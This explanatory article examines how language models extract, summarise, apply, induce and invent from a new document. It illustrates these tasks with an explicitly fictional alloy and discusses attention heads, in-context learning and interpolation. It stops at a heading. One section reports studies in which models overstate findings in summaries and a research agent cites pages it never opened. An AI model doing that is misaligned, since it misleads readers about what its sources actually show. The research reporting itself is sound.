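# Telling Summary and Extraction from Invention in Language Models

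## What separates explaining a new document from inventing something?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People routinely give them documents that could not have been in their training data, such as a contract drafted that morning or a colleague's unpublished results, and get back a clear explanation.

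Explaining a new document and inventing something are different tasks, with others in between, and a model can do well at one and badly at the next. Optimists and sceptics both overlook this when they treat "something new" as a single thing. Optimists reason that if a model can explain a text that was absent from its training, it may be able to go beyond its training in general, and so produce new science. Sceptics argue that a program that learned to predict existing text can only rearrange existing text, however fresh the result looks.

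### Training, weights and context

Most developers keep the details of training private, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published its data, code and intermediate results along with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models. The largest has about 375 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which it processes 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. At each position the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely.

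During reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, for instance with a search engine or a simulated customer. A verifier scores the outcome, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever worked. Training therefore involves more than imitating what people wrote. Even the pre-training data behind *K2-Horizon* includes about 10 trillion tokens of software-generated text. The term "training distribution" therefore has to cover the full range of texts and tasks used to train a model, and how often each kind occurs.

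In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. The model works from its learned knowledge, which training stored in the weights, and from the context, which is the text it receives at the time of use, such as a document and a question. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "chains of thought". These steps join the context as the model writes them.

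In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called a model's learned knowledge a "hazy recollection" of its training text and compared the context to working memory. He said a model asked about a book will get things roughly right, but its answers get much better when the chapter is pasted in. Patel compared the storage involved for one version of Meta's Llama 3. The model's weights have room for about 0.07 bits per training token, while each token of context takes up about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, some 35 million times as much. The ratio proves little by itself, because storing information is different from understanding it, but it makes it less surprising that a model can handle a page it has just received better than a book from its training data.

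### Five tasks on one made-up document

The following document is made up, and so is the alloy it describes. (Electrical resistance, in ohms, is how strongly a material opposes a current.)

> Velite is a new alloy. We measured the resistance of one velite rod as 4.0 ohms at 10 °C, 3.0 ohms at 20 °C, 2.4 ohms at 30 °C and 2.0 ohms at 40 °C. Do not run the rod at a resistance below 2.5 ohms.

| Task | What it asks for | Question about velite | Answer |
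|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Find and restate something in the document | What is the resistance at 30 °C? | 2.4 ohms |
| Summarisation | Restate the main content in fewer words | What are the main points, in two sentences? | The rod's resistance falls from 4.0 ohms at 10 °C to 2.0 ohms at 40 °C. Do not run it below 2.5 ohms. |
| Application | Use a stated rule on a case the document does not cover | Is it allowed to run the rod at 30 °C? | No, because 2.4 is below 2.5 |
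| Induction | Work out from the data a rule the document does not state | What law connects resistance R and temperature T? | R = 120/(T + 20) |
| Invention | Produce a correct or useful result, method or explanation that is in neither the training data nor the context and does not follow by routine application of a stated rule | Why does velite behave this way, and what experiment would test the explanation? | Nobody has one yet |

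Extraction and summarisation use only what the document states, although a summary also takes judgement about what to include. One that left out the 2.5-ohm limit would be accurate but possibly dangerous. Application goes a small step further by combining a rule in the document with a measurement. No sentence in the document forbids 30 °C, but the answer "no" follows from applying the rule to that temperature.

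Induction takes more work. The reciprocals of the four resistances are 3/12, 4/12, 5/12 and 6/12, so 1/R rises by 1/12 for every 10 °C. That gives 1/R = (T + 20)/120, the reciprocal of the law in the table. We can then use the law to calculate values the document lacks, such as a resistance of about 2.67 ohms at 25 °C and a safe limit of exactly 28 °C. But a cubic curve also passes through all four points, and at 50 °C it gives 1.60 ohms where the law gives 1.71. Choosing the law over the cubic assumes that the simpler relationship is more likely to be right.

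Programs could do this kind of induction long before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes BACON, a 1980s system that searched tables of numbers for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Velite would suit that method, since R × (T + 20) is always 120. BACON rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws this way, but it was performing an induction on tidy data, whereas the people who first found those laws had made discoveries. The formula alone does not distinguish the two, so one also has to know what was already known and how much of the work someone had done in choosing the data.

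A grader can check the first four answers against the document, but checking an answer to the invention question takes an experiment. Suppose a model suggests that velite consists of loosely touching grains, and that heat swells them and presses them together, much as sound presses the carbon granules together in an old telephone microphone. To test this, an experimenter could hold the rod at 10 °C and squeeze it. If the contacts between grains matter, the resistance should fall without any heating. That is a decent proposal, and for a real alloy somebody would have to run the experiment. Because velite doesn't exist, the made-up document can only illustrate an attempt at invention, not show that one succeeded.

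King similarly separates software that assists or predicts from what he calls an AI Scientist, which forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them. His early example is Adam, a robot that chose yeast experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses, ran them and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

Velite's resistance falls as its temperature rises, unlike that of ordinary metals. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases like this, where the context contradicts what the model has learned. The conflict can cause errors in any of the five tasks. A careless summary might state that the resistance rises. The error could be worse in application, because for an ordinary metal a minimum resistance means a minimum temperature, and a model that relied on that pattern would advise warming the rod when the operator needs to cool it. In induction, the model would favour a formula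 for a rising line, and in invention it would give a textbook explanation for the wrong effect.

Karpathy ran into something like this in 2025. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the coding models he used kept trying to replace it with the standard one. "They kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not," he told Patel. The models could quote his code accurately. So a question's difficulty doesn't determine whether it involves a conflict, and a conflict can make a model get even an easy question wrong.

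### New to whom?

The definition of invention leans on the word "new", or at least on its equivalent, "in neither the training data nor the context". The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, split the word in two. An idea is psychologically new, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it. It is historically new, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare got there first, but the girl still did something imaginative. (For Boden a creative idea must also be surprising and valuable.)

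When people discuss language models, "new" often has a third sense, which is new to the reader. The programmer Sean Goedecke notes in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that when he asks a model for comments on a draft blog post, the comments are bound to be new because nobody else has read the draft. He rightly calls this trivial. Yet this sense of novelty impresses people most easily, since readers cannot tell from an unfamiliar idea alone where it came from.

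In December 2025, an AI system found an answer that was new in one of these three senses, not new in another, and uncertain in the third. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. For problem 397, the agent found a correct counterexample that appeared to be new. The problem later turned out to be a variant of one set in 2012 to candidates for China's mathematical olympiad team. The answer was therefore new to the people looking at the website but not to the world. It is hard to say whether it was new to the model. Feng and colleagues checked the agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution from the literature, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the solution in training, a danger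 they call "subconscious plagiarism".

That last uncertainty makes it hard to measure whether an idea is new to the model. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) study P-creativity because they think H-creativity is nearly impossible to validate outside open problems with checkable answers. They measure how much a response differs from a reference set of other responses. *CreativeBench* (2026) looks for correct solutions that differ from what the model would most probably have written. Both are reasonable measures of variety, but neither compares an answer with the training data, so an idea the model had memorised but rarely used could still score as new.

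Albalak and colleagues also argue that the two senses of "new" are converging, because anything new to a model that has absorbed nearly everything will also be new to humanity. This is partly right, but *CreativeBench* points out that training stops at some date while the world keeps changing. A model may also remember a paper vaguely without knowing what it says, and it can rediscover something that was in its training data.

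### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also asked how new ideas come about, and her terms for the different ways are now standard. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. The suggestion about velite and the telephone microphone is of this kind. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, without changing its rules. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. A standard example, which appears in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which astonished experts but was within the rules.

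Transformational creativity changes the rules. Boden (2009) gives the example of the chemist August Kekulé in *Computer Models of Creativity*. If every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. Kekulé dropped that rule by proposing that benzene was a ring, which made it possible to conceive of a whole branch of chemistry. Boden admits that the line between transformation and exploration is vague, because even a small rule change permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

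People often rank the three kinds of creativity and put machines at the bottom. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) criticizes academics for using these terms to classify AI's output as "sophisticated search" and therefore "not really creative". This seems a fair criticism of how people use the terms, but it does not fit Boden's own account very well. She held that most of what leading scientists and artists do is exploration, and that Shakespeare's images are combinations. All three kinds can yield an invention in the sense used here.

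In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers. They could easily produce combinations, but producing mostly interesting ones required a store of worldly knowledge that no program had. Language models now have a very large store, but the problem of telling good combinations from odd ones remains. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, compared AI agents' solutions to ten machine-learning competitions with the hundreds or thousands that people had published for each. The agents' approaches were more unusual than those of medal-winning humans, but performed worse. The models were GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B, well behind the best of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do today. It does show that an unusual approach can be a worse one, which is a good reason to keep "correct or useful" in the definition of invention.

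### What a document's absence from training settles

Nobody trained a model on velite before the document existed, so a model that answers correctly can't be remembering the document. In an extraction task, a model that replies "2.4 ohms" therefore very probably took the figure from the page.

The document's newness settles much less for the later tasks, because the method or the answer can be familiar even when the document is new. Training data is full of examples of checking a number against a limit, and formulas of the form a/(T + b) are common too. A model asked to invent an explanation for velite's falling resistance could recite the standard account of semiconductors, in which heat frees more particles to carry the current. That account is in many textbooks, and it fits velite poorly. It normally predicts that 1/R will climb faster as the temperature rises, while velite's climbs in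 a straight line.

A stricter approach is to make sure that the answer is absent from the training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does this in materials science and genomics by asking models to recover exact results that appeared only after their training data ended. This rules out memory of the result, but it doesn't show how far the result is from cases in the training data, and a small step from a known case may need no invention.

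The sceptics' argument is no better. Goedecke points out that people also build their ideas from what they have read and experienced, so learning from existing material cannot by itself rule out invention. He added that language models had not yet had any notable new ideas, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed problems requiring "novel insight" among the things AI could not do. Both statements are now out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a computer-checked proof.

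## How can a model explain a document it has never seen?

A model's weights stay fixed in use, so the document changes only the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to each prediction. Researchers call it "in-context learning" when something in the context makes the model better at prediction or at a task without further training.

### Attention

The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At the current position a head computes a "query" vector q, and for every position so far it computes a "key" k and a "value" v. The score for position j is s_j = q·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

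a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i)

It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the current position. If three tokens score 4, 1 and 0, about 94% of the mixture comes from the first.

Training fixes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but the model computes the attention shares anew for each text. A head can therefore apply a fixed procedure to text that did not exist during training, much as a lookup formula in a spreadsheet works on data entered later.

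### Copying a word that is new

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one such procedure, which uses two heads in different layers. The first head writes into each position a record of the token just before it. The second, the induction head, uses those records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and raises the probability of the token that came next there.

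Suppose a model splits "velite" into "vel" and "ite" and is partway through writing "Do not run the velite rod below 2.5 ohms". An induction head would contribute as follows.

| Latest tokens in the answer | Matching place in the document | Token the head promotes |
|---|---|---|
| vel | "one velite rod" | ite |
| velite | "one velite rod" | rod |
| below | "a resistance below 2.5 ohms" | 2 |
| below 2 | "a resistance below 2.5 ohms" | . |
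| below 2. | "a resistance below 2.5 ohms" | 5 |

In the last row, matching only the decimal point would be useless because the document has five of them. The head has to match several recent tokens, which the definition allows. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where meaning can't help with prediction, so the procedure also works for an invented word like "velite".

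"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. Across 34 models, the heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning sharply improved. Removing them from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper acknowledged that its evidence for large models was only correlational.

Later work supports the copying procedure but not the bigger proposal. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced two small models to chance on made-up token sequences, while a model with 3 billion weights did badly but stayed above chance. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Accuracy depended mainly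 on other heads, called "function vector" heads, which carry a compact numerical representation of the task. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads do matter more than function vector heads in most of the models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

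Copying can also produce the wrong word. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that early in training, models are more likely to predict "John", the name that appears twice. One small model's accuracy at choosing between the two names fell as low as 32%. The heads that copy the repeated name develop first, and a head that suppresses it becomes effective later.

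### Finding the right passage

To answer the question about velite's resistance at 30 °C, the model has to work out which reading in the document goes with that temperature and copy it. The document reads "2.4 ohms at 30 °C and 2.0 ohms at 40 °C", so an attention head that simply copied what follows "30 °C" would lead towards 2.0, the wrong reading.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question about that sentence. One hidden sentence, for example, said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They counted a head as copying a token if the head attended most to that token in the hidden sentence and the model then wrote it. Only about 3% to 6% of heads, which they named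 retrieval heads, copied at least a tenth of the hidden sentence on average.

With its retrieval heads disabled, the model still wrote fluently, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich. Disabling random other heads did little harm. In a more realistic test with questions about news articles too recent for the model to know, disabling retrieval heads cut the score by up to 23.1%. But when the model answered from learned knowledge, without writing out intermediate steps, its performance hardly changed. Finding a fact in a document therefore depends on heads that are largely unnecessary for recalling a learned fact, and when those heads fail, the model can give a plausible, familiar answer instead.

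Newer experiments find the same heads but revise the idea of a small, fixed set. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models from scratch and found that many of the retrieval heads were in place by the end of pre-training, before any training on very long texts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tracked one 8-billion-weight model token by token. On average, about 13 of its 1,024 heads were retrieving at each step, but 238 did so at some point. Disabling whichever heads were active at each step hurt performance far more than disabling a similar number of the heads with the highest average scores. This difference is partly expected because the procedure selects heads already pointing at the token the model is about to write, but the active heads clearly change from one token to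 the next.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction relevant to extraction and summarisation, between heads that copy individual tokens and heads that copy the meaning of whole words. Disabling the meaning-copying heads impaired translation and synonym generation but left verbatim copying intact. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama 2 7B closely paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Another model rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form. A model can copy an ordinary word such as "alloy" by its tokens or its meaning, but it has no stored meaning for "velite", so it has to copy the spelling.

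### Recognising the task

A model also has to identify what kind of answer to give, which copying doesn't explain. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". That word isn't in the prompt, so the model must have learned Curie's nationality in training. The two examples give it evidence that the task is to state each person's nationality.

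Their explanation is that documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well must infer from the first few words that it is in one. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a concept. For a discrete set of concepts, the model's prediction is a weighted sum:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

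Some invented numbers show how the second factor shifts. Suppose that before any examples a model favours "name, then occupation" over "name, then nationality" by 50 to 1, and that each example fits the nationality pattern ten times better. After two examples the odds are 100 to 50, or 2 to 1, in favour of nationality. After four they are 200 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved that in an idealised model the right concept comes to outweigh its rivals in this way, provided that the examples distinguish it from them well enough. Small networks trained on artificial data also learned from examples in the prompt.

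The proof assumes that the prompt's concept is already among those underlying the training data. It therefore explains how a model could select a known task, but it leaves open whether a model can learn a really new one, so it isn't evidence that models can't. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes follow-up work in which transformers (the type of network these models use) handled classes of mathematical function absent from their training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy problems to large models in practical settings. The function vectors that Yin and Steinhardt studied also look like the kind of representation the account requires, one that encodes the task separately from the particular examples.

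This makes it less surprising that a model can explain the velite document. The document contains one unfamiliar word, a handful of new pairings between numbers, and a limit. The model is already familiar with English grammar, ohms and degrees, lists of readings, the "We measured" of a lab report, the "Do not" of a safety notice, and requests to explain short technical notes. It can take the few new facts from the page and use learned knowledge to fill in what resistance is and why anyone would set a limit on it. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found that when the two sources disagree, even the wording of the question can affect which one the model follows.

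### A language from one book

Explaining a new document is harder when its parts are also unfamiliar. Tanzer and colleagues (2023) built such a test, Machine Translation from One Book, using Kalamang, a recently documented language that hardly appears on the web. The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences paired with English translations. It must then translate 50 new sentences in each direction between Kalamang and English. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that a model can learn to translate Kalamang from these materials when they are in its context.

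The book, though, contains both linguists' prose explanations of the grammar and more than a thousand translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately. They pooled the test sentences into one set of 100 and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash either the whole book, only the examples and word pairs, or only the explanations. They scored the translations with CHRF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

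| Material in the context | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 further sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book, yet adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. They seemed to add 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but most of that gap closed when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more cleanly, with a word-by-word gloss under each sentence, which raised the score for examples alone to 33.7. They also found that scores rose with the proportion of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Once they allowed for vocabulary, the explanations gave no significant advantage. A small translation model trained only on the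 book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini given the whole book.

A model would be applying what it read if it used an explained grammatical rule on a new sentence. Most of the Kalamang score seems to come from finding a similar sentence and swapping in the right words, which is closer to the copying described above. The result is still impressive in its way, because the model translated from a language it had not learned, but it is poor evidence that the model learned grammar by reading about it.

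There are reasons not to generalize too far from this result. CHRF++ gives more credit for correct words than for correct grammar, so vocabulary was likely to matter most to the score. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also a small model from 2024, and today's models might make better use of the prose. Grammar did help a little on another task, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, where adding a structured list of the language's grammatical features to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3% over the examples alone. Aycock and colleagues say their results do not show that models are unable to understand books in general.

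### When a summary drifts towards the usual claim

Unlike Kalamang, the language of a scientific paper is familiar to a model, as are the genre and most of the ideas. When summarising the paper, that familiarity can lead the model to leave out the details that make a finding specific. From the velite document, a model might conclude that "velite becomes less resistive as it warms", although the document reports on only one rod at four temperatures.

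Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this kind of overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its source. One source reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary said in general terms that dulaglutide is effective and safe for such patients.

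Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When models were simply asked to summarise them, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's contained one. Claude models stayed closer to the originals, with 19 for Claude 2 and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and across the study their summaries did not differ significantly from the source abstracts. Overall, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full-length articles with those experts wrote of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries.

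These counts include some minor overgeneralizations. Writing "the rod's resistance falls" where the source has "fell" would count, though many careful scientists write that way. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the broader claims were true or justified. Going beyond the source is still a fault in a summary, but the percentages are not rates of serious error.

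The reason the drift runs in this direction is less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models learn from human scientific writing to overgeneralise, and that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They tested neither idea. A follow-up that Peters co-wrote, *Generics in science communication* (2026), adds a third possibility. Models rated unquantified scientific claims higher than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked them. Models may drop qualifications partly because they overestimate the credibility of the unqualified version.

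The problem persists in current models, at least in a related task. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined reports that seven AI systems wrote from many sources. An automated pipeline took the main conclusions from each report, gathered evidence for and against them from the documents the report cited, and scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which they consider materially misleading, was 25–27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Combining conflicting sources is harder than summarising one paper, so these figures can't show whether single-paper summaries have improved since 2025. Claude had the best record in the earlier study but GPT did better here, which suggests that a model family's good record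 on one task may not carry over to the other.

Some of the overstatement may arise before the model has read anything closely. GPT Luna 5.6, another of the seven systems, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce overstatement.

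## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a language model?

The velite document gives the rod's resistance at 10, 20, 30 and 40 °C. Estimating the resistance at 25 °C is interpolation because 25 is within the range of known cases, while estimating it at 100 °C is extrapolation because 100 is outside that range. Sceptics often say that language models can only interpolate. To judge that claim, we need to know what these words mean when the cases are texts instead of temperatures.

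For temperatures, the difference is easy to see. Here are three rules that fit the readings, with the resistance in ohms that each one gives:

| Rule | At 25 °C | At 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| The law R = 120/(T + 20) | 2.67 | 1.0 |
| A straight line through the two nearest readings | 2.70 | −0.4 |
| A cubic curve through all four readings | 2.66 | −7.4 |

The choice of rule hardly matters at 25 °C, but at 100 °C the straight line and the cubic both give a negative resistance, which is impossible for a rod. Only the law gives a sensible answer there, and even that answer assumes that velite doesn't melt or change its structure above 40 °C.

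### Inside and outside the hull

When several numbers describe each case, "between" needs a more general definition. The usual one is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the known cases x₁, x₂ and so on:

x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where every αᵢ is at least 0 and the αᵢ add up to 1

The hull of a set of dots on paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull of the velite readings is the range from 10 to 40 °C. A temperature of 25 °C is inside it because 25 is half of 20 plus half of 30. Getting 100 from the last two temperatures takes 7 × 40 − 6 × 30, and the negative weight puts it outside. Applying the same weights to the resistances gives 7 × 2.0 − 6 × 2.4 = −0.4 ohms, the impossible resistance predicted by the straight line. Large weights also magnify errors. If the reading at 40 °C were off by 0.05 ohms, the estimate at 100 °C would change by 0.35 ohms.

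In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) applied this definition to machine learning. A model interpolates if a new input falls inside or on the boundary of the hull of its training inputs, and extrapolates otherwise. They argued that interpolation almost never happens when inputs have more than about 100 dimensions (numbers describing each input).

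Suppose 100 unrelated numbers describe each case, and we have 100 known cases. A new case has a 2 in 101 chance of setting a record high or low on any one number. A single record puts it outside the hull, and the chance that it sets none is (99/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 14%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a geometric version of the argument, which is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. New cases therefore tend to land near the edge, even when they come from the same source as the training data.

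For points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues give 2^(d/2)/d as the number of samples beyond which a new point usually falls inside the samples' convex hull. That formula seems to be wrong, though correcting it strengthens their conclusion. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite theorems on how many random points it takes before their hull fills most of a shape. For evenly drawn points, the average share of the volume that the hull fills equals the chance that a new point lands inside it. The threshold is therefore roughly d^(d/2) for a ball and 2.14^d for a cube.

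| Dimensions | Formula in Balestriero and colleagues | Ball | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | about 10¹³ | about 4 million |
| 100 | about 10¹³ | about 10¹⁰⁰ | about 10³³ |

The 2021 formula appears to answer a related question, which is how many points one can draw before any of them lies inside the hull of the others. That takes far fewer points. The correction matters for language models because the K2 Team trained its models on 15.1 trillion tokens (about 1.5 × 10¹³), which would be just enough for 100 dimensions by the 2021 formula but far too few by the ball and cube results. Language models typically use more dimensions than that, describing each token with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

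Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and kept a few of those numbers, chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Image classifiers still work well, so the researchers concluded that falling outside the hull does little to predict whether a model will get a case right.

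### The verdict depends on the description

With text, the definition can give an even stranger result. Suppose we describe a text by a list of zeros and ones, where each entry is 1 if a particular token is at a particular position and 0 otherwise. Any average of several different texts has fractions somewhere in its list, so it can't equal another text. Every new text is then outside the hull, however much training data there is, and even adding one comma to a training document would count as extrapolation.

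If we describe the same texts only by their length, nearly every new text is inside the hull. Neither description is very useful, but the definition of the hull allows both. More realistic cases have the same problem. A forecast of next January's temperature is extrapolation if we describe the known cases by date, since next January is later than all of them, but interpolation if we describe them by month of the year, since they already include other Januaries.

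The claim that models "only interpolate" is therefore incomplete without stating how the text is described. If text is described by its tokens and their positions, the claim is plainly false, but that isn't evidence of any ability in the models.

The description that a network builds of its data is a more interesting candidate. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the activity in the last layer before a network's output. The paper used an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, and found that this activity needed only a few dimensions, and fewer in better models. In that smaller space, most test cases were inside the hull of the training cases. So whether the same kind of network interpolates or extrapolates depends on which description is used.

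Compression by itself makes a point more likely to fall inside the hull, because dropping some of the numbers that describe a set of cases can move a point from outside the hull to inside it, but never the reverse. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the original cube lies in the hull of the others, but the resulting maps gave a misleading impression of interpolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is informative only if the discarded directions don't matter to the task. A good classifier plausibly learns to ignore directions that don't matter, such as the lighting in a photograph of a dog, but an ignored direction may start to matter in an unfamiliar case.

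Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull didn't seem to be the relevant criterion. It is probably more useful to ask how far away a new case is. Temperatures of 41 °C and 100 °C are both outside the range of the velite readings, but people would trust the estimate for 41 °C more. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images in its image-classification work lay outside the training hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

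### Gaps, changed rules and new combinations

A point can also be inside the hull but in a gap in the data. Suppose we know the density of ice at −5 °C and of steam at 105 °C, and want the density of water at 50 °C. This is interpolation, since 50 °C is exactly halfway between the two temperatures. But averaging the two densities gives about 0.46 grams per cubic centimetre, and the true value is about 0.99. The estimate is wrong because we have no data on the liquid.

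Statisticians therefore look at the support and the density of the training distribution. The support is the set of cases that can occur in it, and the density reflects how often each kind of case occurs. Liquid water at 50 °C is inside the hull of our two measurements but outside the support if we only ever measure ice and steam. Kalamang, the language from the one-book translation test, appears on the web, so it may well be inside the support of a model's training data, but its density there is so low that Gemini could barely translate it without the book. Applying support and density to text still requires a description of the texts, because almost every long text is unique. We can only count texts "of the same kind", and someone has to decide what makes two texts the same kind.

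A different kind of change affects the correct answers and leaves the questions alone. If x is the input and y the correct output, the probability of meeting a pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs. It changes if someone starts asking about velite at 60 °C instead of 30 °C. The second, p(y | x), is how the output depends on the input. It changes if the rod is velite and the model learned from ordinary metals, whose resistance rises with temperature. The input can then look normal, and more training on ordinary metals only increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Andrej Karpathy's synchronization routine was an example of this second kind of change.

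A case can also be new because it combines familiar parts. Suppose doctors have data on patients who took neither of two drugs, only drug A, or only drug B, and want to predict what happens to someone who takes both. Writing 1 for "took it" and 0 for "didn't", the known cases are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new case is (1, 1). The new case is outside the convex hull of the known ones, but it equals (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). If the drugs' effects add up, combining the known outcomes in the same way gives the right prediction. If the drugs interact, that prediction can be dangerously wrong, and these data can't show whether they do. A request for a sonnet about tax law is mostly like the additive case, but a proof that combines two known theorems may not be, because the difficulty lies in how the theorems fit together.

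A single question can involve several of these changes at once. Controlled experiments, such as those using the OMEGA mathematics problems, are designed to separate them.

### Hyperpolation

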